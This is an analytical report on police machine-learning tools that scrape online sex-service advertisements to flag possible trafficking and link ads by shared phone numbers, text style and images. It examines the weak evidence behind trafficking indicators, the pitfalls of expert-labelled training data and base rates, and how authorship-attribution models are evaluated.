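# Machine-learning surveillance of online advertisements in criminal investigation: privacy, proportionality and proof

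## How police search public advertisements by machine

Police in North America and Europe use software to collect advertisements for sexual services from public websites, pick out those that may involve human trafficking, and link those that seem to come from the same source. Trafficking means using force, fraud, coercion or abuse of vulnerability to recruit, move or hold a person for exploitation. If the victim is a child, prosecutors do not have to show that any of these means were used. The same websites carry advertisements for sex work, which here means the sale of sexual services by an adult who has not been trafficked, whether or not local law allows it. Most of the difficulty in this field arises because an advertisement for a trafficked person can look exactly like one for a sex worker.

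There are too many advertisements for anyone to read them all. *Testimony of Cara Jones* (2025), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, puts the American market at more than 75 million advertisements a year, or over 200,000 a day. Jones runs Marinus Analytics, the Pittsburgh company behind the search tool Traffic Jam. The Police STAR Fund's *Semi automated identification of sex trafficking victims and perpetrators*, a summary of a trial by two English forces, gives a figure for Britain of over 15 million in 2023. These totals count postings, and one person may appear in many. For the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Behind the Profile* (2026), researchers collected 62,900 advertisements from 12 sites in two weeks of January 2026.

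Advertisers also try to avoid detection. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) helps American police with missing-child cases. According to its *Spotlight on AI* (2025), traffickers give children aliases, use makeup to make them look older, mix letters into phone numbers and move the children between states every few days. The person in the picture may have no way to ask for help. Jones described a victim whom federal agents found in Oregon in 2019, confined to a small apartment and silenced by fear and a language barrier, while her traffickers ran a business with 30,000 customer bookings. In the University of Sheffield's *Protecting individuals at risk of human trafficking*, a detective at Thames Valley Police in England explains that his force used to rely on victims coming forward, which they very rarely did.

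A large part of the practical case for collecting advertisements by machine is that they are now spread over many sites. The market was easier to watch when more of it was in one place. Reason (2014) reported that the classified site Backpage circulated 45,000 escort listings a week, and that officers scrolled through them by hand. Pressure on its rival Craigslist to close its adult pages in 2010 had sent advertisements elsewhere. In April 2018 US federal authorities seized Backpage. The same month a pair of bills known as FOSTA-SESTA became law, making it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution and reducing websites' immunity for what their users post. The security company Recorded Future (2022) found that the advertisements then spread over several similar sites. Traffic Jam now covers more than 20 American websites and another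 100 platforms in 60 countries.

### One advertisement, from website to detective

A hypothetical advertisement on a website lists "Mia, 22" in Columbus, Ohio, and describes her as new in town and available day and night. The phone number has the letter O in place of each zero. One of the two photographs is cropped at the chin.

A program visits the site every few hours and copies each new page, with its pictures and posting time, into a database. This automatic bulk copying is called scraping. Investigators can then search for advertisements that are no longer online. Uncharted (2021), a Canadian software company, described a British case in which most of the advertisements that used a victim's photograph had disappeared by the time the police team received the picture. Mia's advertisement also stays in the database after she, or whoever posted it, has taken it down.

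Next the software converts the disguised phone number into ten digits and records it in separate fields with the name, stated age, city and price. Advertisers often print text across a photograph, so Traffic Jam uses an Amazon service to read words in pictures as well as to search for faces, according to a summary of Amazon Web Services' *Marinus Analytics fights human trafficking using Amazon Rekognition*. An error at this stage is easy to miss later, and one misread digit would link Mia to a stranger.

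The software then compares Mia's advertisement with others. It finds her number in four other advertisements, which offer "Lena" and "Kim" in Cleveland and Pittsburgh. It also finds one of her sentences, with the name changed, in a sixth advertisement that carries a different number. It may also use statistical models to compare writing style and photographs, which are weaker links than a shared number. A separate search checks her face against pictures of missing people and, in this invented case, finds no match. The Star's *How a US startup is using AI to stop human trafficking* (2025) reports that Marinus updates its catalogue of these pictures daily.

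The software then looks for indicators, features that investigators believe make trafficking more likely. Jones demonstrated this on a live advertisement, picked at random, for a reporter from the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, whose article The Star republished. In her reading, "new in the area" could mean that someone had brought the woman to Pittsburgh, "exotic Latina" could imply foreign nationals, and "24/7" suggested a lack of the limits an independent sex worker would set. Mia's advertisement has two of those phrases and a shared phone number. The system adds up the weights of the indicators it finds, and if the total is high enough it raises a flag, which marks the advertisement as deserving attention. How well such phrases separate trafficking from sex work is in dispute, but flags certainly change the order in which officers read advertisements. Traffic Jam used to show British officers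 the newest material first; in the trial by Essex Police and Greater Manchester Police, it put the highest risk scores at the top.

All six advertisements now go into a graph, a diagram in which each advertisement, number or image is a point and each shared feature is a line. Uncharted's tool, TellFinder, groups records with common features into what Uncharted's *Expose Hidden Connections* calls "personas". Uncharted (2019) described a graph that connected more than 350,000 advertisements to dozens of massage parlours in the United States and Canada, and analysts gave that graph to the FBI. One weak link can make a graph unreliable. Five of the advertisements around Mia share a phone number, but the sixth is linked to them only by a sentence that anybody could have copied.

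Finally, a human analyst opens the saved pages, checks the number and whether the photographs show one woman or several, and searches police records. British investigators told the Council of Europe, for a study dated April 2022, that they had moved away from plain lists of indicators and now ask whether the advertisement belongs to a network, whether there are signs of coercion and control, and whether the account looks authentic. Mia's analyst can drop the matter, keep watching, or pass it on as a lead, meaning information that justifies further inquiry but does not by itself justify an arrest or a conviction. The companies describe their product in similar terms. VentureBeat's *How AI can fight human trafficking* reports that Traffic Jam narrows the search but does not definitively identify crimes.

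### Four questions in one folder

The folder the detective receives mixes four questions that each need their own evidence, although it looks like a single finding about one trafficker.

| Question | What would bear on it in the invented case | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Do the advertisements share an author? | The phone number, the reused sentence, similar style | Whether a friend, an agency or a copyist explains the likeness |
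| Who is the author? | Subscriber records, payments to the website | Whether the account holder lent the phone or the card |
| Is a crime taking place? | The woman's age, her own account, who keeps the money | Who is responsible |
| Did this person commit it? | Messages, bank transfers, witnesses | Whether a victim posted the advertisement under orders |

Software of the kind described above mainly compares advertisements for similarities, and its risk score is a guess about crime. It provides almost no evidence of anyone's name or guilt. Yet descriptions of these tools easily confuse similarity, suspected crime, identity and guilt. Childhood (2021), a Swedish children's charity, lists Spotlight in its database of tools and says that advertisers post over 150,000 escort advertisements a day. A summary of Amazon Web Services' *Thorn collaborates with Amazon Rekognition to help fight child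 sexual abuse* uses the same number for "child sex trafficking ads", as if every escort advertisement, including those for adults, were for a trafficked child.

The advertiser and the advertised person are also easily confused. The advertiser, often called the "vendor" in research papers, is whoever posts the advertisement, and may be one person, several people or an agency. The advertised person is the one whose services or image it offers. Many sex workers are both. Survivors told the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner that they had neither written their advertisements nor willingly appeared in them. One did not know that a profile existed until the man who made it had taken her to the first client. Another's husband wrote her messages while he beat her. If software correctly attributes all six advertisements around Mia to one writer, police learn something about the advertiser, but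 they still do not know whether Mia is that person, an employee, a friend or a captive.

How far to trust a flag depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of all the advertisements searched that involve trafficking. Recall is the share of those cases that the system finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 advertisements involve trafficking, a base rate of 2%. The software flags 160 of those 200, so its recall is 80%. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, or 490 advertisements. Of its 650 flags, 160 are right, so its precision is about 25%. If the base rate were 10%, with the same recall and the same rate of wrong flags, precision would rise to 64%.

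The real base rate of trafficking is disputed. National Ugly Mugs (2026), a British safety charity for sex workers, holds that the vast majority of people who use these sites are independent sex workers, citing expert opinion but giving no percentage. The Commissioner's researchers found three or more indicators in 59% of the advertisements they collected. Whatever that figure means for the prevalence of trafficking, flagging every such advertisement would leave about 37,000 to read, which would make it hard to set priorities.

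### Who builds the tools and who uses them

Traffic Jam has the clearest record of current use. It grew out of a 2010 undergraduate thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, and Marinus has sold it since 2014. By December 2025, more than 200 agencies on three continents subscribed, including the US Department of Homeland Security, where analysts in 30 field offices rely on it. According to The Star, fewer than 20 employees run the system.

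Jones also told Congress that a British addition, which scores risk and clusters advertisements automatically, "brings hidden networks to the surface". But according to the Police STAR Fund's summary of the trial, the measurable outcomes were "modest" after eight months of operational use, and doubts remained about which risk factors the tool used, how it weighted them, and how far they reflected marketing rather than danger. Some officers felt obliged to act on scores they did not fully understand or believe. The summary suggests that later versions might simply describe active local networks instead of centring on risk. Marinus was nonetheless due to extend the tool to other British forces at no extra charge. The police took part in the trial and had every reason to want it to work, so their reservations deserve more weight than the company's enthusiasm.

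Spotlight concentrates on children. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, built it and first tried it around the Super Bowl of February 2015. Thorn (2024) announced that it was moving the tool to a new organisation under a former vice president, Kristin Boorse, though many descriptions still credit it to Thorn. *AI puts Spotlight on victim identification* (Runyon, 2025) describes the new organisation as a non-profit, also named Spotlight, with more than 8,000 users in the United States and Canada. The software compares escort advertisements with NCMEC's missing-child records. In 2024 this produced 541 positive matches, which NCMEC's analysts checked before telling the police. NCMEC was still using the tool in March 2025.

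TellFinder's current use is less certain. Uncharted developed it under Memex, a search-technology programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Uncharted's *TellFinder* reports that the tool helped to uncover a network, which led to more than a dozen coordinated FBI operations on 15 January 2019. The company still offers the product and mentions hundreds of analysts, but its latest dated case report is from 2021.

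Police in Europe have often built their own search tools. According to the Council of Europe's study, German police had used an automatic search tool on adult websites since May 2020 and found it very helpful. Austrian investigators had web crawlers and could use facial recognition under specific conditions. Norway was building a database of advertisements from one local site. Dutch police were testing a crawler on real cases while they determined whether the law allowed its use in formal investigations, and Moldova already hoped to acquire the Dutch crawler. Swedish police were concerned about using AI to identify victims at all. These answers are more than four years old and do not show what German or Dutch police use in 2026. A Council of Europe press release from May 2026, *Human trafficking in the UK*, praises the UK authorities' use of specialised web crawlers but does not name any.

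Much police work on these sites is still manual. The N8 Policing Research Partnership's *Identifying sexual trafficking online* found that methods ranged from scraping and analytical software to basic manual checks. The project produced the Sexual Trafficking Identification Matrix (STIM), a structured checklist. An officer uses it to assess an advertisement's photographs, language and services and rate the advertisement high, medium or low. Sixteen British forces were using STIM by September 2025, according to CARE's *Digital tool helps UK police identify sex trafficking victims* (2025). Thames Valley Police scored 128 advertisements with it and made 40 visits. Denmark has a semi-automated version, and the Commissioner's researchers applied STIM indicators by machine to all 62,900 of their advertisements. This differs from the checklist's use by officers because no officer reads an advertisement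 before it is scored.

Universities have mostly supplied methods. TrafficVis, from Carnegie Mellon, displays advertisements that the InfoShield algorithm has grouped by shared text. The grouping assumes that one trafficker usually writes the advertisements for four to six victims. Route Fifty's *Algorithm Analyzes Escort Ads to Detect Human Trafficking*, from October 2022, reports both 85% precision and no false positives. These results cannot both be true of the same test, since 85% precision means that 15 in 100 flags were false positives. The article describes police use as a future possibility and mentions no force that had adopted the system.

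Research on hidden markets for drugs and weapons has also contributed to these methods. These markets are on the dark web, which people reach through software that conceals their location, and sellers there often change names. Saxena (2026), in *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, a doctoral thesis at Maastricht University, linked sellers by writing style across seven such markets and then applied the approach to escort advertisements. Uncharted also offers TellFinder for illicit trade on the dark web. Escort advertisements seldom appear there because they need a large audience. Police also search other public listings for trafficking. The Brussels Times article *Europol identifies over 40 potential online human trafficking platforms* reports that 73 experts from 26 countries spent a week in September 2025 searching job boards, dating apps, marketplaces and social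 media, but it mentions no automated tool.

Outsiders can learn what goes into the commercial systems and what appears on the screen, but little about the steps between. Boorse told Runyon that Spotlight had advanced to "perceptual matching" and that it predicts tags for content, but the article explains neither. In testimony, Jones mentioned risk scores without listing the indicators or their weights, and did not say how similar two faces must be to count as a match, how often matches are wrong, or how long Marinus keeps the advertisements of people it never flags. Jones told VentureBeat that Traffic Jam "is not a black box", because it shows its users why it has connected two records. A detective can therefore see that Mia and Lena share a phone number, but neither the detective nor a defence lawyer can look up how often such connections have turned out to be false.

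## Whether an advertisement can show that a crime is taking place

Advertisements rarely mention the coercion or deception that distinguishes the trafficking of adults from sex work. Lugo-Graulich (2022), in *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads*, quotes an American investigator who saw "no obvious indicators in an ad" that would separate coerced from voluntary work. Flagging software therefore has to rely on features that its makers believe accompany coercion. Some systems count those features, while others learn from labelled advertisements.

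### Counting indicators

A system that counts indicators, like the one that scored the invented advertisement for Mia, is only as good as its list. *Platform-Mediated Visibility of Exploitation Indicators*, which compares a British and an American website, reports that the lists came largely from practitioners' experience and from reading confirmed cases. Police Chief Magazine's *Debunking Conventional Wisdom* traces many of them to bodies such as the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. Later studies cited those lists as definitive, although researchers had not checked them against advertisements known not to involve trafficking.

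An indicator that is common in victims' advertisements does not help to identify trafficking if it is just as common in other advertisements. Some investigators read conditions for clients, such as "no blocked calls", as a sign that a trafficker is screening them. Lugo-Graulich found such conditions in 35.4% of the advertisements from trafficking cases and 35.2% of those from cases without trafficking.

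The totals also depend heavily on which indicators are on the list. In an earlier British count of about 17,000 advertisements, the criminologist Giommoni and a co-author found three or more indicators in only 1.7%, and never more than four. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's 2026 research found three or more in 59% and four or more in 39%. Its list included low prices, a broad range of services and being "new to the area". The two projects covered different sites in different years, but the thirty-fivefold gap is probably due more to differences between the lists than to differences in trafficking.

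### Learning from labels

A classifier is a program that learns from examples how to sort items. Its developers give it advertisements labelled, for example, "suspicious" or "not suspicious", and the program adjusts its weights until it mostly reproduces the labels. The developers then test it on labelled advertisements they held back and publish the share it labelled correctly, though in this field the correct label has often been an expert's opinion.

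Tong and colleagues (2017), in *Combating Human Trafficking with Deep Multimodal Models*, built Trafficking-10k, a widely reused dataset of opinions on whether advertisements suggest human trafficking. Three annotators with experience of trafficking cases rated their suspicion of more than 10,000 Backpage advertisements on a seven-step scale from "Certainly no" to "Certainly yes". On 1,000 advertisements that all three read, pairs of annotators agreed 83% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.62. The annotators had no case outcomes to check their answers against.

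Other experts have agreed far less. For Alvari, Shakarian and Snyder's *A Non-Parametric Learning Approach to Identify Online Human Trafficking* (2016), a law enforcement officer and a trafficking survivor labelled the same 150 advertisements. According to Lugo-Graulich, one marked 38 as positive and the other marked 139, and they gave the same answer on only 35. If they had assigned the same numbers of positive labels at random, they would have agreed on about 43. Alvari and colleagues trained their program on labelled and unlabelled advertisements, then sent its top selections back to the experts for verification, which tested the program against the same kind of opinion it had learned from.

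High accuracy on expert labels shows that a program can imitate experts. Suppose the annotators believe that "new in town" is a warning sign. They mark advertisements with that phrase as suspicious, and the classifier learns to do the same. The phrase then predicts the labels on the held-back advertisements very well, because the same people labelled them, even if it has no connection with trafficking.

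Annotators' beliefs about sex work also affect the labels. In Lugo-Graulich's focus groups, several police officers and prosecutors said that nobody would sell sex if they had a choice. An annotator who believes this has little reason to answer "Certainly no". *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (2023) still used the Trafficking-10k labels, six years after their publication, to study which indicators predict trafficking. Of the advertisements in that dataset that received a yes or a no, about a third were labelled suspicious. That figure measures the annotators' suspicion, and nobody knows how many of the people in those advertisements had been trafficked.

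Some researchers have instead used phone numbers from police cases to label advertisements. For *Always Lurking* (2017), the researchers received details of past and recent cases of suspected trafficking, searched for advertisements with the same phone numbers or other identifiers, and labelled those positive. They had few confirmed negatives, so they drew groups of advertisements at random and labelled them negative, assuming that trafficking is rare. They acknowledged that this biased their training data. A program can score well on such data by learning any difference between the police cases and the random advertisements, including the city or the year.

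Greg DeAngelo of Claremont Graduate School and his colleagues later collected phone numbers for more than 41,000 victims and checked them against prosecutors' charges. Those positive examples are much stronger. But, as Lugo-Graulich points out, the team's machine-learning analysis treated every other advertisement in its archive as negative, although nobody knew their status.

Newer models have not removed this problem. *The Traffickers' Pitch* (2026) combines several models, including language models, to find traffickers' recruitment advertisements on job boards. Its labels come from a method based on networks of advertisements, and a positive label means "trafficking-at-risk", not a confirmed case. A large language model can also judge an advertisement without learning from labelled examples, but measuring how often it is right still requires cases with known outcomes, and no model can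 recover facts that the advertiser left out.

### Advertisements from closed cases

Lugo-Graulich and her colleagues at the Justice Research and Statistics Association (JRSA), an American research organisation, used evidence from outside the advertisements to decide whether a case involved sex trafficking. Agencies in California, Georgia, Texas and Nebraska gave them closed trafficking or prostitution cases that involved escort advertisements. The researchers read police reports, interview transcripts and similar records, and checked the facts against the federal definition of sex trafficking, which requires force, fraud or coercion, or a victim under 18. They did not rely on the final charge, because plea agreements and other factors can change it. In one Texas case, a man withheld everything a woman earned, became violent towards her, and eventually pleaded guilty to aggravated promotion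 of prostitution. If a file did not settle the question, the team coded the outcome as unknown.

They then used the phone numbers in the files to pull missing and related advertisements from three archives, one of them TellFinder's, and removed near-duplicates. They kept a random 30 advertisements from any non-massage case that had more, so that a few very large cases would not dominate the data.

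The full collection contained 1,586 advertisements from 318 cases in seven states. The National Institute of Justice's *Unconventional Wisdom* (2024), a summary by the agency that funded the work, gives the total as "over 1,600". The team analysed 323 massage advertisements separately, most of them from DeAngelo's collection. The remaining 1,263 were the sample in the later journal article: 964 from trafficking cases, 108 from cases without trafficking, and 191 from cases with unknown outcomes.

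The main analysis was a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each feature changes the odds of trafficking when the other features stay the same. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. An odds ratio of 2 means a feature doubles the odds, 0.5 means it halves them, and 1 means it makes no difference. The team dropped unknown outcomes and advertisements with missing data, which left 853 advertisements from 75 cases.

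The table gives the raw share of advertisements with each feature and the odds ratio from the team's base model. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the published standard errors, and any value within an interval is reasonably compatible with the data.

| Feature | Trafficking cases (964 ads) | Other cases (108 ads) | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscured phone number | 20.4% | 3.7% | 12.7 | 2 to 79 |
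| Ethnicity of the advertised person | 33.3% | 11.1% | 6.5 | 1.7 to 25 |
| Language suggesting youth | 42.6% | 34.3% | 5.8 | 1.7 to 20 |
| Assurances of trustworthiness | 25.9% | 18.5% | 5.7 | 1.3 to 25 |
| Incall or outcall | 45.2% | 27.1% | 3.2 | 1.2 to 9 |
| Several people advertised | 11.8% | 11.1% | 3.1 | 0.7 to 14 |
| Conditions for clients | 35.4% | 35.2% | 2.4 | 0.6 to 9 |
| Stated age under 23 | 62.5% | 75.0% | 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
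| Movement between places | 34.3% | 61.1% | 0.29 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Available at all hours | 10.9% | 15.7% | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.4 |

The top four features predicted trafficking. "Incall or outcall" (whether the client visits the advertised person or the reverse) was also statistically significant, but the result was unstable when the team varied the model, and they advise against using it. Prices and restrictions on clients' ethnicity did not predict trafficking.

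The obscured phone number has the largest effect and the widest interval, partly because only four of the 108 non-trafficking advertisements (3.7%) had one. In the unknown cases, 21.5% of advertisements had obscured numbers, about the same share as in the trafficking cases. If none of the unknown cases had involved trafficking, the share among non-trafficking advertisements would rise to 15%, and most of the difference between the two groups would disappear. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the result depends heavily on a few case files.

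Movement language pointed away from trafficking, because it was much more common in the non-trafficking advertisements. The category covers phrases such as "new in town" and "in town for the weekend", as well as phone numbers with an out-of-state area code. Police had read these as signs that a trafficker was moving a victim around, but independent sex workers also travel, and novelty attracts clients. The phrase "new in town" was about equally common in both groups, appearing roughly seven times per hundred advertisements. It made up 25% of the movement phrases in trafficking advertisements and only 11% in the others because the trafficking advertisements contained far fewer movement phrases overall.

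In the model, claims of round-the-clock availability had an even stronger negative association with trafficking. The raw difference is small, 10.9% against 15.7%, and the odds ratio of 0.083 appears only after weighting and adjustment, so it deserves some suspicion. Lugo-Graulich and Meyer's *Law Enforcement Guide on Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* (2021) mistakenly reports that such advertisements were "10% less likely" to represent trafficking, and the same mistake appears in the full report's summary. An odds ratio of 0.083 means that the odds were about 92% lower.

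Investigators had repeatedly told the team that they first look for someone who appears young, but young-looking people appeared in only 8.9% of the trafficking advertisements with photographs, compared with 26.3% of the non-trafficking ones. This result contradicts police habit more directly than any other, though the numbers are again tiny, with young-looking people in five of only 19 non-trafficking advertisements that had photographs. Stated ages were no better a guide. Victims were on average 2.7 years younger than their advertised ages, while sex workers were slightly older than theirs.

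These results may not carry over to other advertisements. In massage advertisements, obscured phone numbers and stated ethnicity were not significantly associated with trafficking. Most of the material predates the closure of Backpage, and some newer sites replace free text with tick boxes, which leaves less text for an indicator to match. *A multi-site data sample for analyzing the online commercial sex ecosystem* notes that nearly all studies use a single site. It also describes fraudulent advertisements that collect deposits for a service nobody intends to provide, which fit neither the "trafficking" nor the "sex work" label.

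The sample came from police files. Officers had chosen some cases because the advertisements used youthful language, so the team urges particular caution about that indicator. The 108 negatives came from people whom police had investigated, who may differ from sex workers who never attract attention. The labels also apply to whole cases, not to individual advertisements. The Texas man had one identified victim and two sex workers working for him, and the researchers could not tell whose advertisements were whose. If all the advertisements in such a case are labelled as trafficking, some may be for people who were not trafficked.

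Despite these limits, this is the best evidence available on individual indicators, because the outcome came from a source other than the advertisement. Lugo-Graulich calls for replication with larger datasets and suggests working with sex workers' rights groups to collect more negatives. Until that is done, the study provides stronger grounds for doubting old indicators than for adopting new ones. A police force that built its four predictors into software as settled weights would again be treating unproven indicators as established, although the list would be somewhat better.

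How suspicious Mia's advertisement looks depends on the weights given to its features. On a traditional list, its obscured phone number, "new in town" and round-the-clock availability all count against the advertiser. On the JRSA study's central estimates, the odds ratios for these three features multiply to about 0.3, so the advertisement would be less suspicious than an otherwise identical one without them. The estimates are too imprecise to clear anyone or to justify the flag.

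### From odds to the chance that a flag is right

The guide's "almost 12 times" more likely can still fall far short of proof. Suppose 1% of the advertisements without an obscured number involve trafficking, which is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by twelve gives 12 to 99, or a chance of 12 in 111, about 11%. Roughly eight out of nine advertisements with an obscured number would then be unrelated to trafficking. At the two ends of the study's interval, the chance would be about 2% and about 44%.

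The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that uses many features. Suppose a program has 90% sensitivity (another name for recall) and 95% specificity, meaning that it does not flag 95% of the advertisements that do not involve trafficking. Police run it on 100,000 advertisements, of which 1,000 are true cases. It flags 900 of the true cases and 5% of the other 99,000 advertisements, which is 4,950. About 15% of the 5,850 flags are right. If only 0.1% of the advertisements were true cases, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right.

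The developer of this program could truthfully call it 95% accurate. On a test set where half of the advertisements were true cases, its precision would also be about 95%. To interpret a published precision figure, a buyer therefore needs to know the proportion of true cases in the test set and have some estimate of the proportion on the websites that police will search. The JRSA team warns that its own sample cannot provide this estimate, since it contains far more trafficking than the market does.

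*Platform-Mediated Visibility of Exploitation Indicators* cites research showing that no published framework of indicators is precise enough to identify an individual victim. The JRSA's researchers and the survivors they consulted also conclude that advertisements alone cannot establish trafficking and that police need corroborating evidence.

### When it is enough to rank leads

Defenders of these tools can accept all of this and still argue that a flag only has to help officers decide where to look first. Giommoni and his co-author proposed their indicator count as a quick screen before more thorough checks. The argument has merit because, in the second illustration, an officer who opened flagged advertisements in random order would find a true case in about one of every six or seven, compared with one in a hundred without the program.

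It holds only if the score does put trafficking cases nearer the top, and agreement with expert labels cannot show that. Police have already tried one way of ranking advertisements that did not work. All the agencies that the JRSA team visited had routinely run stings in which officers went through advertisements and called those where the person looked young. They usually found little trafficking, and at least two agencies stopped for that reason. If the JRSA results are right, a system that adds points for "24/7" and "new in the area", two of the phrases that Jones picked out when demonstrating Traffic Jam, might do worse than chance on those features. The third phrase, "exotic Latina", is a better indicator, since stated ethnicity did predict trafficking.

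A unit that can examine 200 advertisements a month needs to know how many of the 200 highest-ranked are true cases, which depends on how well the program ranks the flagged advertisements. The precision of all 5,850 flags is of little use to the unit because it doesn't measure the quality of that ranking.

Officers must also be able to check a lead with little effort before they approach anyone, because a wrong flag can bring police to the door of someone who has not been trafficked. They must not rule out trafficking because of a low score, since the program in the illustration misses 100 of the 1,000 true cases. Survivors in the JRSA focus groups worried about such misses and warned police against formulas such as ignoring any advertisement with fewer than eight indicators.

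When police are searching for a particular missing child, they do not have to infer coercion from an advertisement's wording if they match the advertisement to the child's record and confirm who the child is. Lugo-Graulich suggests that photographs may be more useful for this kind of search than for finding new suspects.

For adults, groups of advertisements may reveal more than single ones. Saxena argues that researchers can study indicators effectively only within clusters of advertisements from the same vendor. One sex worker in the JRSA focus groups listed signs that she thought had to occur together: many advertisements on cheap sites, moves every three or four days by someone without the means to travel, one phone number for three or four women who move together, the same wording for different women, and poor writing. Most of these signs are visible only to someone who has already connected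 the advertisements.

Linking advertisements can also leave it unclear how many people are involved. In one case that began with a missing girl in New York, researchers linked 288 advertisements through 13 phone numbers and found at least 50 names in them. Police had identified two victims, and the researchers could not tell whether the other names were aliases or belonged to people nobody had found.

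## How software links advertisements by their text and images

Researchers used phone numbers to connect the 288 advertisements in the New York case, but many advertisements do not include a number. In *IDTraffickers*, Saxena, Van Dijck and colleagues (2023) extracted phone numbers from only 202,439 of 513,705 Backpage escort advertisements, about 39% (the paper says 37%). To link the others, software has to compare wording and pictures. Researchers call this authorship attribution, which means inferring from style who produced a text or image, or whether two items share an author. Saxena's group at Maastricht has applied it to escort texts, and then to texts and photographs together.

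### Phone numbers as labels

To train and test a model, the researchers needed advertisements that they already knew belonged together. Backpage advertisements carry no user names, so the researchers used phone numbers instead, linking two numbers whenever one advertisement listed both. Advertisements whose numbers were linked, directly or through other numbers, formed a group and got the same label, which stands for one advertiser. In the invented case of Mia, if one of the advertisements for "Lena" also listed a second number, every advertisement with that number would join Mia's group.

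The group discarded advertisements without a phone number and labels with fewer than five advertisements. The remaining 87,595 texts, under 5,244 labels, make up the IDTraffickers dataset. They come from 41 American cities and date from between December 2015 and April 2016.

The labels can be wrong in two ways. An advertiser who uses two phone numbers and never lists them together gets two labels. Two advertisers get one label if unrelated people have used the same number or the software misreads a digit. The program that reads disguised numbers got every digit right in 98.9% of its test cases, but the collection behind that test held only 390 real numbers, alongside 100,000 artificial ones. For the Backpage advertisements, Saxena checked that five runs extracted the same numbers, which would not reveal a mistake repeated in all five.

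In *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis*, Freeman, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) doubt labels of this kind because earlier research found more complete links when it also used images. Their own dataset is much newer and larger, with 240 million American advertisements from June 2020 to February 2025. They connected advertisements that shared identical text or a matching perceptual hash, a short code that stays almost the same when someone resizes or lightly edits a picture. The resulting graph joined 19.8 million different texts and 88 million image codes.

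If one advertiser copies a picture from an unrelated advertiser, that method merges their groups of advertisements. After enough of these merges, a large part of the graph becomes a single group that cannot plausibly belong to one advertiser. Researchers call this group the giant component. Freeman and colleagues left it out of their training data and assumed that each of the other 1.88 million groups came from one source. They then used their trained text model to help break the giant component into smaller groups.

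### Turning an advertisement into numbers

Before training, the Maastricht group masked phone numbers, email addresses, ages, dates, links and post numbers to protect privacy. Masking also stops a model from simply reading the phone number that produced the label. The group left names and places in the text because the tools for removing them made too many errors. The layout of the phone numbers also remained. In one correct match that the group examined, both advertisements had the same "@" and slashes around the masked digits. The way an advertiser writes a phone number can help link advertisements, but not those without a number, which need this method most.

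The model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. A general-purpose model does this badly for escort advertisements because they differ so much from ordinary prose. Punctuation, emojis, blank spaces and random characters make up about 47% of the units in IDTraffickers, compared with 11% and 12% in two standard authorship datasets.

Two kinds of training improve the embeddings. In closed-set identification, the model learns from labelled examples, as a flagging classifier does, to choose the advertiser from a fixed list that is assumed to contain the right one. In contrastive learning, the program compares items directly and adjusts the model's weights so that the embeddings of one advertiser's items move closer together and those of different advertisers move apart.

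For contrastive training, Freeman and colleagues assembled four million sets of three texts, the first two from the same group of advertisements and the third from a different group. The third text had to share some distinctive words with the first, so the model could not succeed just by spotting common vocabulary and had to find subtler differences.

An image model is trained on the same tasks using photographs. Saxena wanted it to capture recurring backgrounds, poses and clothing, so that the software could link two pictures from one advertiser even if they showed different people.

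### Ranking by similarity

To compare two embeddings, a and b, the software usually calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means the two lists point in more similar directions. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

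When a new advertisement arrives, the software computes its embedding, compares it with every embedding in the archive and lists the closest first. This is a form of open-set verification, which means deciding whether two items share an author when the true author may not be on any list of candidates. The advertiser does not need to have appeared in the model's training data. However, the software returns a ranked list even when the archive contains no true match. If whoever posted Mia's advertisement had never posted another, it would still list the most similar advertisements by other people.

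The Maastricht group scores these lists by R-precision. If the archive contains ten other advertisements from the same advertiser, the tester checks the first ten results. If seven of them are from that advertiser, the score is 0.7. This is both precision and recall, because the number of results checked equals the number of correct ones in the archive. A detective cannot calculate the score in a live case, since nobody knows how many advertisements there are to find.

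The best model's average R-precision on IDTraffickers rose from 0.16 to 0.885 after training on escort advertisements. The test advertisements were new to the model but came from advertisers in its training data. The model did worse for advertisers with fewer advertisements, which matters because somebody who has just started posting has only a few.

### Known advertisers and new ones

For its next dataset, MATCHED, the group added photographs. The dataset contains 27,619 texts and 55,115 images from seven American cities, again from Backpage in 2015 and 2016. Saxena counts 3,549 advertisers, but this is the sum of four regional totals, so it counts many advertisers more than once. The group trained its models on the South, which has 1,450 labels, and kept the Midwest, West and Northeast for testing.

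The table compares two tasks. In the first, the model had to choose the right advertiser from a list of those in the South. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and counts every advertiser equally, however many advertisements each has posted. In the second, the model ranked advertisements from the three other regions.

| Training material | What the search compares | Macro-F1, known advertisers in the South | Average R-precision, other regions |
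|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Texts | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Images | Images | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Texts and images | Texts | 0.98 for the joint model | 0.74 |
| Texts and images | Images | as above | 0.15 |
| Texts and images | Both | as above | 0.72 |

The joint model's R-precision for texts was 0.92 in the South and 0.74 elsewhere, although the scores for the three other regions (0.66, 0.80 and 0.74) average 0.73. Comparing these scores is a fairer way to judge how much accuracy the model lost than subtracting 0.74 from its 0.98, which is a score on a different measure.

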